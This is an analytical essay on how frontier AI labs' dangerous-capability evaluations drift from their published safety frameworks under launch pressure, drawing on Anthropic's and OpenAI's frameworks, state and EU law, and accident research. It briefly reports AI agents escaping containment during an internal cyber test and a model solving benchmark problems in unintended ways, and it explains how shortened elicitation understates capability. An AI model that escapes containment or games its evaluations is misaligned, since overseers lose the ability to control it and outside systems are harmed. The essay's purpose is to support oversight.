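# How safety evaluations at AI labs depart from their written procedures under launch pressure

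## What the written procedures require, and what counts as drift

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and many publish a document, called a safety framework, describing how they will do it. The framework sets out which severe risks the company tests for, when it tests, and what it will do about the results. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its Preparedness Framework. The testing that staff carry out in the weeks before a launch does not always match these documents. Disputes about the mismatch often become confused early because people use one word for several different things. For example, a shortened test may be an authorised exception or the result of gradual change that nobody chose, and the two look the same from outside.

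METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first one was published that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include some form of accountability, but only nine cover when evaluations take place, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, so some frameworks contain no requirement on these points that a company could depart from.

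### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The results help determine whether the model has reached a threshold, the level of capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Because a threshold like this is defined in words rather than as a test score, somebody always has to judge whether a score shows that the model has reached it.

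Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can change a result a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that on one automated test, switching from the standard scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and supplies it with tools) to an experimental one more than doubled the same model's performance.

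A snapshot is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. Companies test snapshots while training continues, so the version they test may not be the version they release. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing the company's tests and their results. It is usually outsiders' main evidence of what the company did.

### One evaluation from start to finish

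The Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, describes the whole process from first test to release decision. Version 2.2 of the RSP applied at the time. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 on 24 February, a few weeks after the launch, and the current version is 3.4. Anyone comparing a model's tests with the policy therefore needs to find the version that applied at the time.

The older policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models cross thresholds. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4.6. It was harder to determine whether the model had crossed either of two higher thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. A model crosses CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crosses AI R&D-4 if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely.

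Anthropic began testing during training. It evaluated several snapshots with ordinary safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without safeguards or harmlessness training, and the final release candidate. It included the helpful-only versions because a model's refusal to answer a question about pathogens reveals little about whether it could have answered. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, and Anthropic used the highest score. A late schedule could reduce the number of snapshots tested and especially the time for testing the release candidate, which comes last. Because only the highest score counts, skipping a snapshot can only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

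Most of the tests were "rule-out" evaluations. If a model scores below a set mark, the company concludes that it lacks the capability of concern. A score above the mark means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. "Rule-in" evaluations have a higher bar and look for positive signs that a model has crossed the threshold. During the automated tests, staff gave the model tools, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to get around them. This work, called elicitation, has no natural end, so a team with two days for it will stop sooner than a team with ten, and no one can tell the difference from the final score. Weak elicitation biases the result in one direction, by making a model look less capable and so easier to clear.

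By the time of Opus 4.6, the automated biology tests were largely no longer useful for ruling out CBRN-4, because the model scored too well on them. Anthropic relied instead on expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, and on uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model. In one trial on creative biology, participants with the model did about twice as well as the controls, though experts did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another expert trial, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and still made critical errors that left participants with unworkable protocols.

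Trials with people take longer than automated tests, and the schedule had already shaped the procedure here. Anthropic ran the red teaming and the uplift trials on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, and disclosed this in the card. It justified the substitution by comparing automated test scores, which made it confident that the earlier snapshot and the released model had comparable risk-relevant capabilities. This argument is reasonable, but similar scores are poor evidence of equal capability if both snapshots score near the maximum on many of those tests. A tighter schedule would mean running the trials on an even earlier snapshot or with fewer participants.

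Three specialist teams, for biology, cyber and a newly formed group called Takeoff Intel, then summarised the findings in a capability report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, independently reviewed and critiqued the report. Anthropic also consulted external experts on the final results, after which Takeoff Intel issued a final version and the reviewers commented again. At this stage, a launch date is more likely to limit what the lab can do about the critique than to prevent it from being written. Reviewers who find a gap two weeks before release can ask for another experiment, but two days before release they can only ask for a paragraph of caveats.

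The report and the critique went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decided that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither higher threshold, though Anthropic repeated an earlier warning that ruling them out with confidence "is becoming increasingly difficult". For AI R&D-4, the model had roughly reached the preset scores below which the threshold could simply be ruled out, so the conclusion rested mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of sixteen employees. When results are ambiguous, decision-makers can order more testing or decide on the evidence they have, and more testing is more likely to delay a launch that is near. The chief executive, who shares in this decision, is also responsible for the company's commercial timetable.

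Anthropic had promised a report on the risk of sabotage by any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, after the launch, having said in the model's system card that the report would follow shortly. The report was late only if a rule set an earlier date, and the promise of a report does not by itself require publication before release.

Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company did not think this created a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent dangerous goals. But it warned that teams on compressed timelines "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

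### Drift and its neighbours

Drift is a gradual, usually unplanned widening of the gap between a written procedure and what people do. Several other things produce the same gap. To see how they differ, suppose a framework calls for two weeks of expert red teaming on the release candidate, and a model ships after one week.

An evaluation exercise has drifted if it lasted two weeks for one model, eleven days for the next and seven days for the current one, and nobody decided to halve it. Each team treated the previous launch as normal, and the written procedure stayed the same.

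A workaround is an informal way of getting the job done when following the procedure is slow, blocked or impractical. For example, if the experts' accounts fail for a week, staff might get by that week by replaying prompts from the last model's red teaming. The workaround becomes drift if the next team keeps using the recycled prompts after the accounts are working again.

A waiver is a recorded and authorised decision not to follow a requirement in one case. Here the Responsible Scaling Officer signs a note before launch approving one week for this model and giving the reason. The two-week rule still applies to the next model. In a deliberate violation, a manager knows that the rule applies and has no permission to set it aside, but stops the exercise early anyway. The manager may also let the system card imply that the exercise ran in full.

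A sensible adaptation departs from the wording of a procedure but keeps its purpose. For example, if experts show on the sixth day of a two-week test that the model has crossed the threshold, and the company applies the stronger safeguards at once, finishing the test could not change the outcome.

A formal amendment changes the rule itself, so that what would have been a breach can become compliant. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and log the differences. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also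 publicly rewrote its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cyber test.

In all six versions, outsiders see the same one week of red teaming. The versions differ in who knew, who decided and what they wrote down, which outsiders seldom see. Even with full information, the line between adaptation and drift can be hard to draw. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after discovering that the model had solved some problems in unintended ways. For one configuration, staff blocked the leaks and reran the eleven affected problems, and the model still got eight right. For another, they skipped the rerun and marked three answers wrong. That shortcut can make a model look weaker than it is, which is harmless on a benchmark that advertises the model's skill but unsafe in a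 test for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's current policy allows some departures if the company reports them. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and it commits either to keep its risk mitigations as described there or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. This resembles a waiver, except that the company may record the deviation after it happens. The clause covers mitigations such as security and misuse controls, not the conduct of evaluations. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy in general, and the board receives a quarterly update on those reports.

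Drift is a departure from a written procedure, so a company can avoid it and still be unsafe if its framework is weak. A compliance review checks whether a company followed its framework, and an adequacy review checks whether the framework and its execution are good enough to keep risk low. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a third-party compliance review about once a year, and specifies that the review will not assess substantive outcomes. Most proposals for outside scrutiny of labs differ in how much of each kind of review they would require.

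### Three grades of evidence

A lab's departure from its procedure is admitted if the lab itself has stated it, reported if the evidence comes from staff or journalists, and inferred if outsiders deduce it from public documents. For instance, outsiders may infer a departure when a lab promises a test in its framework but gives no result for it in the system card.

Each grade of evidence has its own weakness. An admission usually establishes that something happened, but the company chooses what to admit and how to describe it. In its passage on time pressure, for example, Anthropic concedes a practice that could weaken an evaluation, without saying that the practice broke any rule. Employees may know things that no document contains, yet see only their own part of the process, and some have left on bad terms. Anyone with the documents can draw an inference and easily check it, but a missing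 result may mean either that staff never ran the test or that the company did not publish the result.

These grades do not establish the cause of a departure, and a launch did not necessarily cause a departure that happened close to it. The release candidate exists only shortly before release, so almost any problem in testing it will occur near a launch, whatever the reason. Broken software, a shortage of specialists or a test that has stopped being informative can each cut an evaluation short even when no one is in a hurry. Stronger evidence would be a record, written at the time, in which someone gives the deadline as the reason, or a comparison showing that the same team ran the full procedure when it had no deadline.

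### What makes the documents binding

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the RSP still describes itself as one. California changed the frameworks' legal status with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

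California's SB 53, archived in full by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, implement, publish and comply with a framework covering, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds and how it reviews those assessments when deciding to deploy. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which it can do in a system card. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days.

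A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state attorney general can sue. The statute also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a violation on reasonable grounds. This protection matters for the reported grade of evidence.

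The law sets almost no standard for the testing itself and instead holds each company to what it chose to write. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A drawback is that a vague framework is easier to obey than a precise one. The penalty for each violation is also small for these companies, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue even for a developer that only just qualifies as large.

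It is also not obvious which document the law binds. Anthropic notes in its RSP that it meets SB 53's requirements through separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with the California law and the European code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The two OpenAI documents overlap, but the newer one depends on legal computing thresholds that the older one does not use, and their definitions of catastrophic risk may differ. California's definition covers only risks of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab could therefore drift from its best-known policy without breaking the law. An attorney general might argue that the statute covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, including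 the voluntary policy. Critics have already alleged breaches of SB 53.

New York's law is similar to California's and will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each required topic, while California asks only how it "approaches" them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with fifteen days in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Registration for large developers has opened, and the state attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted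 a frontier-AI law, as AEI notes.

The AI Act is the binding law in the European Union. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with it, and its safety chapter deals more directly with how companies test. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template drawn mainly from the Code, shows what a company's procedure might contain: light evaluations at set points in development, such as each doubling of effective computing power, and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. When a procedure includes trigger points like these, outsiders have dates they can check.

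The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including the duties for models with systemic risk, since 2 August 2026, the date announced in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

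## Why practice moves away from procedure: what organisational research has found

Laws such as California's hold a company to the procedure it wrote. But researchers who study accidents in industry, transport and the armed forces have found that hardly anyone follows a written procedure exactly, including people who work safely. They distinguish work as imagined, the job as the people who wrote the procedure picture it, from work as done, the job as people carry it out with the time and tools they have. Some gap between the two is normal. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain why the gap tends to widen and why the people closest to it seldom notice.

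### Rules as limits and rules as resources

After decades of research on industrial safety, Rasmussen (1997) argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that part of the gap between procedure and practice comes from how people write instructions. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, but the worker has several under way and must settle questions of timing and method that the writer could not foresee. Even operators in nuclear power plants modify their instructions, and Rasmussen thought their violations quite rational given the workload. Civil servants who want to protest without striking can "work to rule", following every rule exactly, which is disruptive because normal work depends on departing from the rules. Because such departures are routine, investigators who look for a broken rule after an accident will easily find one, whether or not it had much to do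 with the accident.

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 and finds two opposed views of workplace safety rules. On one view, experts work out the safe way to do a job, management imposes it, and violations are bad behaviour to stamp out. On the other, rules are a resource for skilled people, and a large part of competence is knowing how to adapt them to situations that the rule-makers never met.

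How much people have to adapt a rule depends on the kind of rule. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, distinguish goals, which state an outcome; process rules, which state how to arrive at a decision; and action rules, which state what to do. "Do not release a model that gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon" would be a goal, "assess the risk before deployment" a process rule, and "run two weeks of expert red teaming on the release candidate" an action rule. An inspector can easily check an action rule, but it will have more exceptions, and following it may sometimes be dangerous. A goal has fewer exceptions, but somebody has to translate it into behaviour, which Hale and colleagues note requires time, motivation, competence and authority.

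A launch date first reduces the time available for evaluation. Most of the important thresholds in safety frameworks are written as goals, so evaluation staff have to choose the tests, the number of attempts and the score that counts as worrying. These choices can change from one model to the next even if nobody edits the framework.

When people do not follow a rule, Hale and colleagues advise managers to ask whether the fault lies with the rule or the person, then enforce the good rules and redesign or scrap the bad ones. In part 2 of *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys add that the people who follow the rules should help keep them up to date through regular discussion with supervisors and experts. They offered this as a framework to be tested in the field, not as a proven method. It is attractive for AI evaluation, where tests go out of date quickly and staff often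 know more than the people who wrote the policy. However, an evaluator who decides that a test is uninformative may be right, but also saves work by skipping it. Expertise does not remove this conflict of interest, which a deadline makes worse.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, developed a theory of how sensible local adaptations add up to a disaster. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines a 1994 accident in which two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The crew of a single airborne radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both flights. Leveson, Allen and Storey also analysed the accident.

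Snook defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure", according to his book's publisher, Princeton University Press. In his explanation, planners write rules for the whole operation, designed for the moments when all its parts must fit together. On most days the units barely depend on one another, so a rule meant for coordination looks like wasted effort to the unit following it, and the unit finds a quicker way. Nothing bad happens, and newcomers learn the quicker way as the normal one. Each unit knows about its own shortcuts but assumes that the others still follow the written rules. When something eventually makes the units depend closely on one another, they act on beliefs about each other that stopped being true long ago.

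This drift from procedure differs from ordinary sloppiness because each local change may be reasonable. A supervisor who inspected one unit would find competent people doing their work, but nobody inspects how the changes in different units combine, which is where the danger lies.

An AI lab could drift in the same way. Suppose a biology team starts running its expert trials on early snapshots because later ones don't arrive in time. The engineers who prepare the snapshots stop checking the early ones carefully, because they believe nobody uses them for final results. Either change alone would matter little, but together they mean that, a few days before launch, a decision about the released model rests on a capability report that used trials of a snapshot nobody had carefully checked. This example is hypothetical, but its division of labour is real. At Anthropic, three specialist teams contributed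 to the capability report on Opus 4.6.

### A boundary nobody can see

Rasmussen's theory doesn't depend on units working apart, as Snook's does, and assumes only that people want to save money and effort. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the organisation goes broke, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the last an accident may happen. People constantly try small variations in how they do the job, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Overall, these variations move work towards the edge where accidents happen, because management pushes work away from the economic edge and staff look for ways to reduce their own load.

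People would presumably stop before the edge of safe operation if they could see it. Rasmussen's model explains why they cannot. Dangerous industries use several layers of defence so that one failure does no harm, which also means that a worker who skips one layer sees no effect. How close that worker is to an accident depends on whether people elsewhere have skipped other layers, which the worker cannot know. Under steady pressure to cut costs, the defences are therefore likely to decay together.

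Rasmussen illustrated this with the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge. His diagram of the causes includes the ship's stability, excess loads and passenger numbers, the ferry's transfer to a port with a different berth, a changed docking procedure and time pressure from operations managers. People in separate departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to run their own part efficiently. He thought that if one last mistake had not triggered the accident, another probably would have.

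Frontier labs also test models in layers, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. A team that shortens its red teaming can assume that the automated tests would have caught anything serious, while the people running those tests rely on the red teamers to do the same.

Rasmussen doubted the obvious remedies. If managers widen the safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. A safety campaign counters the pressure to economise only while it lasts. He preferred to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people near it and let them practise working there. This would be hard for a lab, since nobody yet knows how much untested capability is too much. Rasmussen's model contains no quantities, so it cannot predict how fast work will move towards the boundary or how far away the boundary is. It also cannot distinguish a company that has stopped short of the boundary from one that has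 not reached it yet, since neither has had an accident.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rocket joints, had failed. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. The presidential commission's report left the impression that NASA managers under severe schedule pressure had knowingly broken rules to launch on time.

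In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she began her research believing that NASA's rules had been broken. She picked the three most controversial apparent violations to study closely, and more than a year into the project she discovered that the actions had complied fully with the rules. She then worked through the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews.

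Vaughan found that one sequence kept repeating. After a flight, engineers discovered O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and classed it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and came back. The accepted damage then served as a precedent, which made it easier to accept slightly worse damage the next time. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. The engineers who made these risk assessments later opposed the final launch.

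After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the shuttle's boosters. The project manager waived it before each remaining flight that year, although the problem had not been fixed. Members of the Challenger commission were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception. But waiving a rule before every launch in effect replaces it, even when each waiver is properly authorised, as these were.

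Vaughan traces the failure to stop this partly to the training of managers and engineers, whose profession expects compromises between cost, schedule and safety. Concealment plays little part in her account. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on eroding O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive, while the erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences". Reports also got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy. At the lowest level of NASA's pre-launch review, engineers spent a whole day arguing over thick packages of charts; at the top level, the same material took up two pages and ten minutes. Everybody still knew about the damage, but the summaries left out the doubts about it, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. A capability report that condenses weeks of testing for a chief executive could leave out doubts in the same way.

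NASA normally required engineers to show that it was safe to fly. In a teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch, managers instead asked Thiokol's engineers to prove that it was unsafe, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The engineers had no test data on how cold affected O-ring erosion, partly because NASA had made collecting it a low priority after deciding that the risk was acceptable. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation to delay. An evaluator who asks for another week to investigate an odd result could face the same difficulty, because they would need that week to gather the evidence that justifies the delay.

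The Board wrote its report after a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing. The Board found that managers had again come to accept a risk in small steps. After a large piece of foam came off in October 2002, they scheduled corrective action for after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. These findings seem to strongly support Vaughan's theory, but they are not an independent test of it, because Vaughan worked on the investigation and wrote a chapter of the report.

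The same report contains evidence that schedule pressure alone does not produce drift. When NASA found wiring faults, or cracks in a part whose failure could plainly destroy the shuttle, it stopped launching, sometimes for months. The people, budget and political pressure were much the same, but NASA had never classified those faults as routine. For a lab, this suggests that the first decision to accept an anomaly deserves more scrutiny than later ones.

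### How much a clean record is worth

NASA's managers were reassured by earlier flights that had returned safely, and a lab with many uneventful launches may be reassured in the same way. A short calculation shows that such a record justifies little confidence.

Let p be the chance of an accident on any one launch. If launches are alike and independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an accident is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this chance equal to 5 per cent and solve for p:

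p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After twenty launches without an accident, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per launch is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. If the true risk were higher than that, the chance of twenty launches without an accident would be less than 5 per cent. The true risk may be close to zero, but twenty launches are too few to show it. Even with a 5 per cent risk per launch, an organisation would have about a 36 per cent chance of completing all twenty without an accident.

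NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle launches before Challenger. At 95 per cent confidence, that record showed only that the chance of failure was below about 12 per cent per launch. The 87 missions between Challenger and Columbia passed without a major incident, but taken alone they lower that bound only to 3.4 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would take 299 launches in a row without a failure.

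The calculation overstates how much AI companies can infer from past launches, because it assumes that successive models are alike and independent. If each model is more capable than the last, twenty uneventful launches of weaker models are weaker evidence about the next one than the formula assumes. If the same faulty test cleared all twenty, they are closer to one trial of the procedure than to twenty. A shuttle accident is also obvious at once, whereas somebody might misuse a model months after its release, so a launch that seems uneventful now may still lead to harm.

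A lab also has other evidence, such as test results and monitoring of how people use the model, which could justify a much lower estimate of risk if it is good. NASA also had other evidence in the damaged O-rings, which revealed far more about the danger than the number of safe landings did, but engineers interpreted the damage as a sign that the joint could tolerate it.

### The argument that AI labs are drifting

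Barkett, Graham and colleagues apply this research to AI labs in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), which they describe as the first sustained attempt to do so. They take four mechanisms from the earlier literature and illustrate them with the Challenger disaster, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and at AI labs it comes from commercial rivals and from competition between the United States and China. Past success gives false assurance, in the form of good benchmark scores and earlier models that caused no catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues add that this record is now less clean, because in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another organisation's live systems. Structural secrecy arises because safety teams,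 product teams and leadership have different information and incentives. At Three Mile Island, operators had long handled small anomalies informally, and when a valve stuck open they could not work out what the reactor was doing. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the aviation regulator, and AI companies write, conduct and enforce most of their own evaluations.

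Barkett and colleagues think that labs are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because all four mechanisms operate at once in young organisations. NASA had a mature standard to depart from, whereas in a new field whatever companies currently do tends to become the standard. They also argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. Vaughan's findings support this, which is a problem for anyone who relies on compliance reviews. A reviewer who checked NASA's waivers against its rules would have found them in order.

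The evidence about labs themselves is thinner. Barkett and colleagues assert that the burden of proof has shifted at AI labs as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite date from 2018 or earlier, years before any lab had a safety framework, so those three cannot document what happens in a launch meeting. The evidence on structural secrecy is better, though still only of the reported grade, and includes public statements by safety researchers who left the labs.

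Barkett and colleagues say they chose cases with detailed records, since only exhaustive investigations show how small decisions accumulated, and such investigations follow disasters. That is a fair reason, and they acknowledge that the cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. But the study therefore includes no organisation that bent its rules for years under the same pressure without harm, or that noticed the drift and corrected it, though there may be many. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but this is not very surprising because those studies set out to apply the concept.

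Hindsight makes the pattern look clearer than it was. Vaughan found that fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before Challenger's launch, but that the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. This made the night look like a simple contest between worried engineers and reckless managers. NASA also delayed launches often. Challenger's last flight had already slipped three times, and the engineers who opposed it had earlier obtained a two-month delay. An observer at the time could reasonably have concluded from these delays that the safety system was working.

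Not every departure from procedure makes disaster more likely. Hospital staff often work around a procedure to get a patient treated, and the operators Rasmussen described modified instructions that did not fit the plant. An evaluator who drops a test that every recent model passes, and uses the time for a harder one, has departed from the written plan and improved the evaluation. A count of departures would not distinguish this evaluator from one who dropped the test to save a day.

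Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that present conditions at labs are consistent with normalization, but that "consistency is not proof", and that the same facts are consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They concede that a physical seal is much easier to inspect than the safety of a model, and that people in AI safety are far more aware of such risks than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They reply that awareness does not help much if the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

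Revisions to a company's safety framework may show whether it is learning or normalizing deviance. A company that is learning is likely to revise its framework after new information about safety emerges, and to make thresholds more precise or stricter. One that is normalizing deviance is likely to revise it after competitors' moves, and to make the wording more permissive. Researchers could check this against the published versions of the frameworks, though the timing will often be ambiguous because labs now release models so frequently that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch.

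A larger difficulty is that the method examines changes in the text, whereas drift, as Snook described it, changes the work while the text stays the same. A lab could leave its published framework unchanged for two years and score perfectly on this measure while shortening its evaluations at every launch. To detect that, a researcher would need to compare evaluation records from one launch to the next.

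## Shortened and omitted tests

The amount of testing each model received is the easiest thing to compare between launches. Evaluation is the last big job before a release, so it loses time whenever an earlier job runs over. Suppose a company plans 100 days of training and then 20 days of evaluation, with the launch on day 120. If training takes 10 per cent longer than planned, it ends on day 110, and the evaluators have only half the time they planned for, even though nobody decided to test less.

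The company could delay the launch instead of shortening the tests, but marketing staff, customers and partners have already planned around the date. All of them would notice a delay, while only the evaluators and a few reviewers would notice a shorter test. If the framework specifies when to test but not for how long, the evaluators have no required duration to cite when they object to a shorter test.

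### What goes first

Staff who are short of time tend to cut work whose absence won't show in the results. They may cut elicitation short, because a half-finished effort still produces a score. They may also run a test once instead of ten times, because the result takes up one line of the system card either way.

Trials with people are hard to speed up, and Anthropic had already run those for Opus 4.6 on an earlier snapshot. Outside testers usually have to wait until the company has a version it can share, and they get whatever time remains. Tests of the final version come last, and a company that has already tested a similar version can argue that more tests would add little. This order will vary with how each company organises its work.

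Most of these cuts, like weak elicitation, make testers more likely to find the model safe. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not look hard enough. Shortening tests for misbehaviour has the same effect, because a model that rarely deceives people is less likely to be caught doing so in 50 scenarios than in 500.

Shortened or rushed tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. Cutting a question set from 200 questions to 50 makes the score noisier, which can raise it as well as lower it. Hurried staff may also miss a software fault that makes a model look more capable than it is. However, they have more reason to investigate an alarming score than a reassuring one.

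### The value of repeated attempts

A short calculation shows how much a single cut can matter. Let p be the chance that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, and the company sets its threshold at a 50 per cent chance of at least one success. With ten attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, which is above the threshold. With five attempts it is 41 per cent, and with one it is 10 per cent, both below. The same model therefore crosses the threshold only if it gets at least seven attempts.

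Real attempts are seldom fully independent. If the model lacks a necessary fact, it will probably fail all ten times. Suppose a test contains many tasks, and the model can never do half of them but succeeds at the rest in 20 per cent of attempts. Its average over single attempts is still 10 per cent, but with ten attempts at each task it solves only about 45 per cent of the tasks, just short of the threshold. When tasks differ in difficulty, ten attempts add less than the simple formula suggests. They could add more if the model learns from its failures and tries something different each time.

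The calculation also assumes that the model's user can recognise a success. Someone hacking a computer system knows at once whether an attempt has worked. But a novice with ten protocols for growing a pathogen may not know which one is sound, and a protocol picked at random still has only a 10 per cent chance of working. Dropping repeated attempts therefore probably distorts cyber evaluations more than biological ones. In either field, a company can prevent the problem by setting the number of attempts before testing starts.

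### Anthropic's review of its first year

The fullest admission of omitted tests is a review Anthropic published on 15 October 2024, when it replaced the first version of its RSP. The review listed four shortfalls in Anthropic's compliance with that version.

Anthropic had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval set by its policy. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without amending the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an amendment. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which it answers several times and the testers keep the best answer. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish a safety margin mentioned in the policy,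 a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. It explained that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the autonomy tasks, because Anthropic believed the new tasks were a stronger test of the same ability, which would make the change sensible. It is harder to accept for the missing elicitation. Best-of-N gives a model repeated attempts at a task, so a lab that leaves it out will measure lower capability and infer a smaller risk. Anthropic had disclosed the omission in an internal capability report, thought substantial under-elicitation unlikely, and began to track such gaps systematically. It was probably right about the models of 2024, which were much less capable than today's, but its judgement rested partly on the affected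 tests.

The review does not attribute any of the four cases to a launch date. Staff missed the testing deadline for the late evaluations because they were improving their elicitation, which is the opposite of what usually happens when a launch is near. Still, Anthropic responded by extending the interval from three months to six "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation", which supports the idea that deadlines harm tests.

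On the favourable reading of that change, Anthropic found that its rule was causing rushed work and fixed the rule. Staff had produced better evaluations by running slightly late, and a thorough test twice a year may catch more than a hurried one four times a year. Anthropic also announced the change and gave its reason, which organisations seldom do when they drift from their procedures.

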